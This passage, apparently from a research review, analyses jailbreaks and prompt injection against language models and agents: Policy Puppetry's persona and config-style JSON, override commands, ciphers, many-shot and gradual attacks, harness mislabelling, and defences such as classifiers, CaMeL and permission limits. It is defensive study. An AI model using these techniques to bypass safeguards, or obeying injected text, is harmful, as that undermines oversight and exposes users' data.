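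They then cut the cost by checking most conversations less thoroughly. The protected model already computes activations as it writes, so a linear probe can read them at almost no extra cost. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls a separate classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe passed about 5.5% of conversations in real traffic to the classifier. The table compares four versions of the system. Paid testers looked for high-risk attacks, defined as those that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

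| System | Compute cost, first version = 100 | Real traffic refused | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

If the original 23% overhead applies to the first row, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which is a large saving. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when the team reran it.

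The gain in security is also uncertain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks, so finding only one could partly be luck. Anthropic tested its own system, and the final version faced about 1,700 hours of attacks. Expert testers outside the paid programme eventually found attacks that worked across the test questions on the third system in the table, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

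These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not designed to catch a persona that insults people or reveals a PIN, and each new topic would need its own definition of what to block.

Classifiers that detect prompt injections can be much more disruptive. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences for agents on simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. Even without an attack, two classifiers, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by between a quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Ordinary emails and documents are full of instructions, whereas instructions for making weapons are rare in ordinary traffic, which probably explains much of the difference in disruption.

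### Separate channels for instructions and data

A developer can mark all outside text as data instead of guessing whether a passage contains an attack. *StruQ* (2024) does this with a front end, a program that places the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate parts of a structured query. The researchers then trained models to answer these queries by following instructions in the prompt but not those in the data.

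StruQ sits partly inside the model, because the front end can mark the boundary but the model must be trained to act on it. The trained models were secure against a wide range of human-written attacks, including some adapted to the defence. They were also more resistant to computer-optimised attacks than before, but not secure against them.

Separate channels also don't help when the user is the attacker, because a request to play a villain is a legitimate use of the instruction channel.

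### How agent software labels text

The separation of instructions and data can be no more reliable than the software that labels each passage. This software, often called a harness, assembles the model's input before each step an agent takes. *When Context Gets Root* sorts the labels used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into three levels, from most to least trusted: system and developer messages, users' messages, and tool results.

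The labels differ between providers. OpenAI and Google return tool results as separate items, while Anthropic's interface puts them inside a user message as specially marked blocks. A harness that copied the text out of such a block without its marking would present the tool result as a user's request.

Something similar can happen when one agent delegates work to another. The main agent may read a file and write a task based on it, which the harness then passes to a second agent as a user message. The second agent cannot detect that part of the task came from the file. *When Context Gets Root* examined six coding tools, and attackers could exploit this kind of relabelling in all of them to give untrusted text more authority.

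In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 refused an instruction it had read in a file but followed it when it arrived as a user's message. An automatic reviewer rated the action as high-risk, then approved it because the record seemed to show the user's consent. The second agent had ranked the messages correctly, given their labels. More training on the ranking wouldn't fix a wrong label and could give it more influence.

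A harness could prevent such errors by recording where each passage first entered the system and never raising its level later. Summaries and delegated tasks make this harder, since a model may blend the user's words with text from a web page. The cautious rule is to give the result the lowest level among its sources. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the same need in systems with several agents, where one agent can read an injection stored in a database and pass it to another.

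### Limits on what untrusted text can trigger

Permission limits are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and they restrict what happens next. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

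*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. The interpreter, an ordinary program, carries out the plan and passes values between its steps.

In one of their examples, the plan has three steps:

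1. Read the messages in a work channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send a message to that address saying "Meeting at 3pm".

Suppose one of the channel messages contains an instruction to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no tool for deleting files and the plan contains no such step. The model can only return a value for the email address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this protecting the control flow, meaning which actions happen and in what order.

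The attacker could still attack the data flow by getting the quarantined model to return a false address, which would send the message to a stranger. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short program called a policy checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy could stop a confidential document from going to an unauthorised address, even if the address came from a manipulated web page.

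Someone has to write these policies, and Bob's message shows why that is hard. If the policy blocks every address found in untrusted text, it stops the attacker but also blocks the user's reasonable request. If it allows any address from the channel, a false one can get through. The interpreter will enforce either policy reliably, but it can't determine which one the user needs.

Dongol tries to define more precisely what a limit should prevent. The definition compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same limits but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the imaginary one.

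Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. If the instruction also makes the assistant send a private reset code, that counts as a leak, because the reference agent would never send the code.

Dongol proves that one simple limit meets this standard. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Withdrawing the email tool a few steps later is not safe, because the model could obey the injected instruction in between. The proofs, which a computer checked, cover any plan fixed in advance. They assume that each injection causes a single call, that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on the secret, and that the attacker sees the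 agent's messages but not their timing.

An agent that has to reply to an email after reading it needs to keep its email tool. It could ask the user to approve the reply, but the approval has to cover the exact text. If the user only approves sending the next email, an injected instruction could make the agent use that permission to send a different one.

The definition of security covers only leaks. An agent that deletes a file because of an injection may leak nothing and so count as secure, and an agent that blocks every action would count as perfectly secure. The proofs also exclude agents whose model decides on each action as it goes, since these agents have no fixed plan to compare against.

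### The price of a fixed plan

In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this reduction as comparatively modest, citing earlier tests, and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing plans. CaMeL also ran much more slowly than simple prompts and filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

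This drawback comes partly from requests that make an agent's actions depend on outside text. A user might ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The agent can't plan its actions before reading the list, and the list is where an attacker would put an instruction. Without a defence, a fixed set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on two more specific kinds.

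This is a problem for separating instructions from data, because here the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data. Two other defences that Ma and colleagues tested, Progent and DRIFT, often allow only read-only tools for open requests, so the agent can read the to-do list but can't act on it. This is secure, but users who wanted an agent to save them work may well switch the protection off.

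### Which harms each protection can stop

A developer choosing between these protections has to start from the harm. The table applies them to four cases.

| Harm | Input and output classifiers | Separate channels | Permission limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's role-play request produces a forbidden answer | Can block it if they cover the topic | No help, because the request is a genuine instruction | No help, because the model only writes text |
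| A user gets a secret PIN out of a chatbot | A check on the reply can catch it | No help against a direct request | Help only if they keep the PIN away from the model |
| A web page makes an agent email a private file | Help if they recognise the attack | Make it less likely | Can block the email |
| A web page puts a false claim into a summary | Unlikely to notice | Help against hidden instructions, but not false statements | Can restrict what later steps do with the summary |

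Permission limits give the strongest assurance for private files and payments, where a program can check a specific action, but they do little against the best-known jailbreaks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that CaMeL assumes the user's first message is harmless and doesn't inspect the agent's final answer. When someone asks a chatbot to play a villain, the request comes from the user and the villain's speech is the final answer, so even a perfect policy on tool calls would not apply because no tool is called.

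## What the persona and the format each contribute

A developer who wants to stop prompts that mix role-play with JSON needs to know which part makes them work. Software could rewrite structured text in the user's turn as plain prose before it reaches the model, but that would not help if the persona is responsible. If the two are much more effective together than apart, a developer who tests them one at a time will overestimate how safe the model is.

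### Policy Puppetry

The best-known example of the combination is Policy Puppetry, which HiddenLayer announced in April 2025. Its prompts combine a piece of fiction with text that resembles a policy file, in a format such as XML, INI or JSON. HiddenLayer's *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025) lists models from eight developers that the technique worked on, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, which were then among the newest.

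HiddenLayer, quoted in SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, says the prompts work because the model treats the text as policy that overrides the system prompt and safety training. This explanation is close to role confusion, but the company's results show only that the prompts worked, not why.

Those results show whether the attack worked on each model, but don't include success rates. One success is enough to support the company's main claim, that someone can break the model, but an attack that worked once in fifty attempts would be reported the same way as one that worked every time. Some reasoning models also needed adjusted prompts, so no single fixed text worked on every model. The number of tries matters here, as it did in the bounty test on GPT-5-Mini.

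HiddenLayer reported no controls either. To show that combining the fiction with the policy format caused the successes, it would have had to send the same requests in plain wording, with only the fiction, and with only the policy format. According to TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), the tested prompt also used an encoding, which could account for some of the successes.

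The company sells tools for detecting attacks, and it concluded from its results that developers need such tools. The results are still quite believable, given how many other jailbreaks worked on models of that period, but the company's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. Nobody seems to have published an independent retest on models from 2026.

### Four versions of one request

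The missing experiment is simple. As before, the system message contains a PIN and forbids the model to state it. The user asks for the PIN in four ways: in plain prose, with a persona, in JSON laid out like a configuration file, and with both the persona and the JSON format. Everything else stays the same, including any claim that disclosure is allowed, since otherwise the JSON version might succeed because of that claim rather than its format.

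Suppose the model reveals the PIN at the following rates, which are invented.

| | Prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2% | 8% |
| Persona | 10% | 30% |

The persona alone adds 8 percentage points and the JSON alone adds 6. If these effects simply added up, the combination would reach 2 + 8 + 6 = 16%. It reaches 30%, and statisticians call the difference the interaction:

interaction = 30 − 10 − 8 + 2 = 14 percentage points

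By this measure the combination is clearly stronger than its parts, but the extra effect disappears when measured in odds. The persona multiplies the odds of a leak by about 5.4 and the JSON by about 4.3. Multiplying the original odds by both factors gives a predicted leak rate of 32%, slightly more than the 30% in the table. A model that adds up separate clues on the log-odds scale, as in the earlier sum for tags and style, could therefore produce these rates even if the persona and the format don't reinforce each other.

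The 14 points are extra leaks, so they matter to anyone protecting a secret, but they aren't good evidence of a mechanism that only the combination triggers.

The experiment would also need many attempts, because the estimated interaction combines the random errors of four rates. With 100 independent attempts per version, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 points either way, so the true interaction could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 points. With 400 attempts per version, the margin would be about 6 points.

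### Personas on their own

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that personas found by an automated search cut refusals by 50–70% across several models and raised the success rates of other attack methods by 10–20%. Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. On one standard set of requests, a persona lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0% because the model mostly deflected the requests instead of refusing them.

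The persona therefore appears to have almost completely defeated the model's safety training if refusals are counted, but to have had almost no effect if harmful answers are counted. In the PIN experiment, the equivalent of counting harmful answers is counting leaks. The gain for other attack methods also suggests that a persona can matter more when combined with another attack than alone, but Zhang and colleagues did not pair personas with JSON, and they put the personas in the system message, which an ordinary user can't write.

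Personas also vary widely in their effect. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested everyday role prompts that people share online, which assign the model jobs such as translating or teaching. Depending on the role, susceptibility to jailbreaks fell by up to 10 points or rose by up to 50, and the subject of the role did not readily explain the direction. Researchers would need to repeat a two-by-two experiment with varied personas to learn much about personas in general.

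### Formats on their own

Some of the closest evidence on format comes from *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a HiddenLayer study whose first author had also worked on Policy Puppetry. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, nearly all of them harmless. In most of the conflicts, the lower-ranked instruction came in a tool result, and the study varied how that instruction was presented.

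When the instruction simply came after the legitimate content, models followed the higher-ranked requirement 75.4% of the time on average. Formatting meant to make the instruction look separate from the data lowered this to 69.6%. A detailed warning in the system message about tool outputs reduced the effect of the formatting from 6.8 points to 4.6.

A drop of about six points is modest, and for at least one model the formatting made the attack less effective. The result fits role confusion, because the request's apparent position changed but its wording hardly did. But this was not a retest of Policy Puppetry, because McCauley and colleagues varied the layout only in tool results, not in users' messages, and did not vary persona framing.

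A structured format can also weaken an instruction. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gave the same policy in prose and in JSON to a model that screens coding agents for leaks of sensitive data. The model was 6.1 percentage points more accurate with the prose version. With the JSON version, it was more permissive and wrongly flagged fewer harmless cases (1.3% compared with 3.0%).

One explanation the paper offers is that models may read JSON as data rather than instructions, as OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec said they should. The paper didn't test this explanation. Its policy was also genuine, so the result doesn't show how a model would treat a forged one. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that JSON formatting alone gives a prompt authority. If prompts that look like configuration files work, the resemblance probably matters more than the JSON syntax.

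### The nearest thing to the full comparison

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. They divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the answer, and tested all eight combinations of these parts on harmful requests from two public collections. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over three small open-weight models.

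| Parts around the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% |

The interaction is 50.9 − 17.7 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 20.7 points. This time it also appears on the odds scale, where multiplying the odds predicts a rate of only about 32% for the combination, compared with the actual 50.9%. The odds comparison is rough because the rates are averages over different models and prompts. So in at least one case, a persona and a set of instructions have a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest.

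The size of an interaction also depends on what else is in the prompt. Calculated the same way, the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions is 34 points without the persona and −3.5 points with it. With the persona, either one alone already raises the rate of harmful answers to about 50%, which leaves less room for a further increase. The interaction with the persona may not actually be negative, because up to a quarter of the answers in these conditions were neither refusals nor clearly harmful, and a different judge might have labelled them differently.

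These results don't isolate the effect of JSON, because the closing instructions were in prose and told the model what to do as well as how to format its answer. Some also mentioned a simulation, so they included a little of the fiction. The three models date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that did include JSON. Combining techniques raised the number of harm categories in which attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded from one to five out of seven. Adding the persona to the other two techniques made no difference, and the paper reports no results for the persona or the JSON alone.

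Chowdhury and colleagues also examined how role-play changes a model's activations. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the difference in activations between the two. When role-play removed a refusal, this difference kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the words of the request, but only 9–14% at the point where the answer begins. When the model still refused, 26–30% remained at that point. These figures come from the later layers of three models, on one of the two collections.

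The models therefore still seem to have represented the request as harmful, but this had less influence on the answer. Adjusting the activations just before the answer restored refusals, which shows that these activations affect whether a model refuses. However, some adjustments were far too indiscriminate to serve as a defence. One kind raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

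### What each view predicts for the PIN

If models judge authority by how text sounds, the effect should depend on what the JSON contains. JSON that reads like a configuration file should raise the leak rate, while a shopping list in JSON should not. An even simpler control is possible. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), which compared requests for different output formats, included one that asked only for square brackets, to separate the effect of a data format from that of structure in general.

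If role confusion explains these jailbreaks, the persona alone should add little, because a user who asks the model to play a pirate isn't posing as the system. But in the invented rates, the persona adds more than the JSON does, which would be hard to explain by role confusion alone.

The view that safety training has gaps fits the invented rates more easily. A persona can create competing objectives, an unusual format may be missing from the training examples, and examples with both are probably the rarest. But this view would also fit many other sets of rates. A stricter test would train a copy of the model to protect secrets from personas in prose and from plain requests in JSON, but never from personas in JSON. If safety training works only on the kinds of prompts it includes, the rates for the persona and the format alone (10% and 8%) should fall much further than the rate for the combination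 (30%).

If models can instead learn instruction priority as a general rule, all four rates should fall in the same test, including the rate for the combination the model never saw in training. Researchers would also have to show that the model hadn't just learned to refuse prompts that contain personas or JSON. To do this, they would need to pair each version of the request with a matching one that the rules allow. Guo and colleagues produced such requests for their over-refusal tasks by having an attacking model reword harmless requests to sound forbidden.

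People who want the protection outside the model have no particular reason to expect one version to leak more than another. They predict that a program checking every reply for the PIN would cut all four rates, whatever the cause of the leaks. The size of the cut depends on what the program counts as a leak. *IHEval* (2025), which includes tests with a secret password, counts a defence as failed if the reply reveals the password or repeats more than half of the distinct words in the system message. A rule like this catches some replies that an exact search for the secret would miss. But if the pirate tends to spell numbers out and the JSON version gives digits, the check would work better on one than on the other, and the researchers would have to read a sample of replies to notice.

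## How these prompts compare with other kinds of attack

Persona framing and structured prompts are two common ways to attack a language model. Some other attacks exploit the same weaknesses, so a defence against one may also help against another that looks quite different.

### Six other kinds of attack

In a plain override command, the user tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The command is clearly a user's message, so a model that follows the instruction hierarchy should ignore it.

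Encoded or translated requests are forbidden questions written in a cipher, an odd spelling or another language. They exploit mismatched generalisation, as the Base64 attacks on GPT-4 did, and can also get past a filter in front of the model.

Gradual persuasion starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, attributes the method's success to models' tendency to stay consistent with their earlier replies. Each message looks harmless by itself, so checks that examine one turn at a time have trouble detecting the attack, as Shida and colleagues note.

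Kumari describes many-example prompts, which fill the model's input with invented exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests. These prompts can contain hundreds of examples.

Computer-optimised strings are sequences of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that a program finds by searching for ones that make a model comply. The best-known search method needs access to the model's internal calculations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) contrasts this with role-play prompts, which ordinary users write without that access.

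Indirect injections, described earlier, are instructions hidden in web pages or files. The attacker never prompts the model directly and needs no account on the service.

| Attack | Weakness exploited | Channel | Access and skill needed | Transfer between models | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Safety training that doesn't reach every character | User's turn | A chat account and ordinary writing | Common, but success varies widely | Training on varied characters, checks on the reply |
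| JSON resembling a configuration file | Trust in text that looks official | User's turn | A chat account and some familiarity with data formats | Reported for many models, without success rates | Training on the instruction hierarchy, checks on the reply |
| Plain override command | Weak ranking of instructions | User's turn, or text the model reads | Almost none | Probably depends on each model's training | Training on the instruction hierarchy |
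| Encoded or translated request | Safety training narrower than the model's understanding | User's turn | A chat account and an encoding or translation tool | Only to models that can decode the request | Filters that decode text, monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| Gradual persuasion | Consistency with earlier replies | Several user turns | A chat account, patience and some skill | Varies widely | Filters that read the whole conversation |
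| Many-example prompt | Tendency to continue a pattern | A very long input | A model that accepts long inputs | Little direct evidence | Filters that read the whole input |
| Computer-optimised string | Sensitivity to unusual sequences of tokens | User's turn | Model internals and computing power to find one, almost no skill to reuse it | Some, but newer models resist better | Newer safety training, checks on the reply |
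| Hidden instruction | Weak separation of instructions from data | Web page, file or tool result | A place to put text that the model will read | Success differs greatly between models | Separate channels, permission limits |

The transfer column is the least certain, because few studies measure transfer separately for each kind of attack.

### Why published success rates can't be pooled

The published success rates for different kinds of attack come from tests too different to compare directly. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists 88% for optimised strings, nearly 100% for ciphers and more than 70% for conversations led by human attackers. The first figure comes from Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, the second from GPT-4, and the third from models with extra defences.

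The third figure comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Human testers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences with reported attack success rates below 10% under automated, single-turn attacks. Because people wrote the successful attacks and also spread them over several turns, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra turns contributed.

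Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same 15 models. Success rates ranged from about 2% to 65% with one turn and from 8% to 88% with several. Using several turns raised the success rate by more than 54 percentage points on two models but lowered it on three. Multi-turn success rates on one model were 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on, so a model's name alone doesn't identify what a study tested. *RedDarwin* (2026), which tested ten categories of attack on the same 50 requests, likewise found that the most effective category differed between models.

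Attempt limits differ too. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public record of safety tests on 1 December 2026. For requests about chemical weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt, which was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For hidden instructions, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the chance of success within 15 attacks, which was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. If attempts were independent, a 5.7% chance per attempt would grow to

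1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁵ ≈ 59%

within 15 attempts. The published figures differ by a factor of 2.5, but on the same attempt limit they would differ by a factor of about 25. The real gap is probably smaller, since repeated failures tend to fall on the same difficult requests. The two figures also measure different harms, so neither version shows which model is safer.

### Judges that count useless answers

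Two judges can produce very different success rates even with the same model, requests and number of attempts. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that existing evaluation methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. One reason was that jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so it complied but gave poor answers.

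StrongREJECT uses requests that can only be answered with specific harmful information. An automated judge scores how much useful information the reply contains, and its scores matched human judgements more closely than those of earlier methods.

A judge that checks only for refusals would count a wrong PIN as a success, which could distort comparisons between kinds of attack. Working in a cipher plausibly reduces a model's ability more than speaking as a pirate does, so such a judge would overrate the cipher attack relative to the pirate one.

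The loss of ability may be disappearing as models become more capable. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) as evidence of this trend. The latter paper examined 28 jailbreaks, 19 using ciphers and nine using other techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and optimised strings. Judges still have to check the content of replies, because a capable model can deflect a request without refusing it, as GPT-4o-mini did in the persona tests described earlier.

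One reply per prompt is also too few. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to each jailbreak prompt and scored them with StrongREJECT from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1, so a study that sampled only one reply could have recorded either result.

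### The AI Security Leaderboard

The best comparisons use the same requests, judge and attempt limit for every attack. The AI Security Leaderboard, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026, does this for four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it (for instance, with a persona), 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. Software combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. None of the attacks adapted to the model's replies.

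The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones from that domain, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack "universal" for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

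Against Grok, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks (6%) and 385 of the 500 expert attacks (77%) were universal. Against Gemini, 18 of the random attacks (2%) and 231 of the expert attacks (46%) were universal. No attack was universal against Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a jailbreak, even Grok complied with only 15 of the 360 requests in ten tries each, so the attacks increased compliance. All four developers have since released newer models.

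The judge makes the counts conservative. Three automated evaluators had to agree that a reply complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content. When the team compared them with human labels on 600 replies, they had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack with a true success rate *p* would have a measured rate of

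0.764*p* + 0.023(1 − *p*)

Reaching 75% would require *p* to be about 98%. It seems unlikely that 385 attacks were that reliable, so the judge's misses are probably concentrated in particular domains and kinds of answer. The count of universal attacks may still be too low.

The cost estimates should be read with more caution. Timm and colleagues estimate that someone with their tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, $278 for Gemini, and more than $14,200 for each of the other two models. The last figure is a lower bound based on zero successes in 1,000 random attacks, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 lower bound in biology, where the random attacks also failed, so the figure mostly reflects how many attacks the team tried. The estimates also depend on how cost is defined.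 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, whereas the technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens attacks before confirming them.

### What the leaderboard shows about types and combinations

The public report withholds details that could help attackers and identifies some techniques only by number, so readers can't compare personas with structured data. The techniques varied widely in effect. Some raised success consistently across both weaker models and all the domains, while others helped only in some cases. The expert chose five techniques far more often than the random search did, and all five raised success on average. Five that the expert avoided had almost no effect or made attacks worse.

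Timm and colleagues write that jailbreaks often become more effective when attackers combine techniques, and they recommend that developers test combinations. This is plausible, but they don't compare individual techniques with the same techniques combined, as a two-by-two test would. Their clearest evidence is about the choice of combinations. The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini.

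The expert seems to have found the same kind of weakness as the random attacks. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, random and expert attacks tended to do well on the same pairings, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A low-effort random search might therefore give developers a good idea of where a model is weak, even if it greatly underestimates how weak.

The results also bear on whether protection should be placed outside the model. In biology, the providers' systems blocked 81–100% of plain requests before the model generated anything, and random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. In chemistry, Gemini's system blocked less than 3% of plain requests, and random search found universal jailbreaks for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's system also blocked less than 3%, but random search found no universal jailbreak for that model. Something else must have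 protected it, perhaps its training or a later check on its reasoning or reply.

### Why jailbreaks transfer between some models

The leaderboard's four models responded very differently to the same attacks. Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict such differences. A jailbreak transfers if it works on one model, the source, and also on another, the target.

The study tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,329 prompts, which combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests. A prompt's strength was its average score over ten responses from the source model. The prompt counted as successful on the target model if its best score there was at least 0.5.

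To measure how similar two models are, the team gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded their activations at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. If *G* and *G*′ are the two models' full sets of such links, the similarity is

*m* = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

The similarity between two models is the number of links they share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, one model might place a question about bread closest to questions about cake, soup and flour, and the other might place it closest to questions about cake, soup and beer. They share two links out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. Using harmless prompts keeps the models' refusals from affecting the measure.

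Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target, in both directions for every pair. When two models were very similar, strength never predicted success poorly. For less similar pairs, the predictions varied but were sometimes good too. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity therefore looks like a good sign that jailbreaks will transfer, but they may also transfer between less similar models.

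A correlation could arise only because similar models had similar safety training. To address this, the team trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, mixed with the imitator's own refusals of harmful ones. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one of three pairs and by 0.10–0.12 in the other two. Prompts that were strong against the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied, although the imitator's training data included none of that model's responses to harmful requests.

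Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent their input, and that gaps in safety training aren't the whole explanation. The experiment supports a role for representations, but the two explanations are compatible, since a model's representations may determine which new prompts its safety training generalizes to. Two models that group prompts the same way could then have the same gaps. This account fits the finding, described earlier, that a new pretraining run changes a model's vulnerabilities far more than reordering its safety examples does.

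The main results pool all 33 strategies, so they don't show whether personas transfer more readily than formats. They also cover only three imitation pairs, and the models are now old. The measurement is worth repeating on newer open-weight models, particularly because companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

### What "universal" means

A "universal" jailbreak can mean different things. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, uses the word for a recipe that repeatedly gets harmful and accurate information from a model. FAR.AI uses it similarly, for one attack that works on most requests in a domain. HiddenLayer called Policy Puppetry universal because it worked on models from many developers.

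The leaderboard shows how much these meanings differ, since hundreds of attacks worked reliably across requests on Grok but none did on Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transfer results also suggest that a prompt's success on several models is weaker evidence of universality than it seems. If those models represent text in similar ways, their failures partly reflect a shared weakness. A claim about all models would need tests on models chosen to be dissimilar. Outsiders can't choose commercial models this way because the similarity measure requires access to the models' activations. A more modest claim would state which model versions the prompt worked on, how often it worked, and whether its wording stayed the same.

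Breadth is also a poor measure of harm. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that in the Frontier Model Forum's framework, the capability a jailbreak adds limits its overall rating. A prompt that works everywhere but offers attackers nothing new would therefore rank low.

### A family of their own?

Recent classifications put role-play and JSON prompts in different categories. *JailBound* (2026) places role-play among attacks that hide a request inside a scenario, and JSON among attacks that rewrite it in a formal language. It puts attacks that mix several tactics in a separate category. Timm and colleagues treat JSON, YAML and XML as interchangeable settings of one technique.

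Persona and JSON prompts are probably better understood as examples of two wider families of attack. One imitates authority through fake system messages, forged reasoning, JSON that resembles a configuration file, and web pages with instructions that pose as the user's. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. That sounds like the configuration-file trick used through another channel, though he was describing a trend and gave no success rates.

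The other family of attacks changes the context. A persona, a conversation that builds gradually and a long run of invented examples all change what kind of reply would fit, and none of them requires text that appears to come from a more trusted source.

JSON prompts don't all belong to one family. A fake settings file imitates authority, whereas a request for a reply in JSON changes the context. A harmful question merely laid out as data is closer to a cipher, because it relies on a form that safety training may not have covered. Ciphers and optimised strings don't fit comfortably into the two families, so the division is useful but incomplete.

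How an attack is classified affects what a developer should test. A developer worried about fake settings files should also try the same false claim in plain prose and on a web page, since a defence that only detects JSON syntax would miss both. Tests for villain role-play should also include long conversations that never mention a character.

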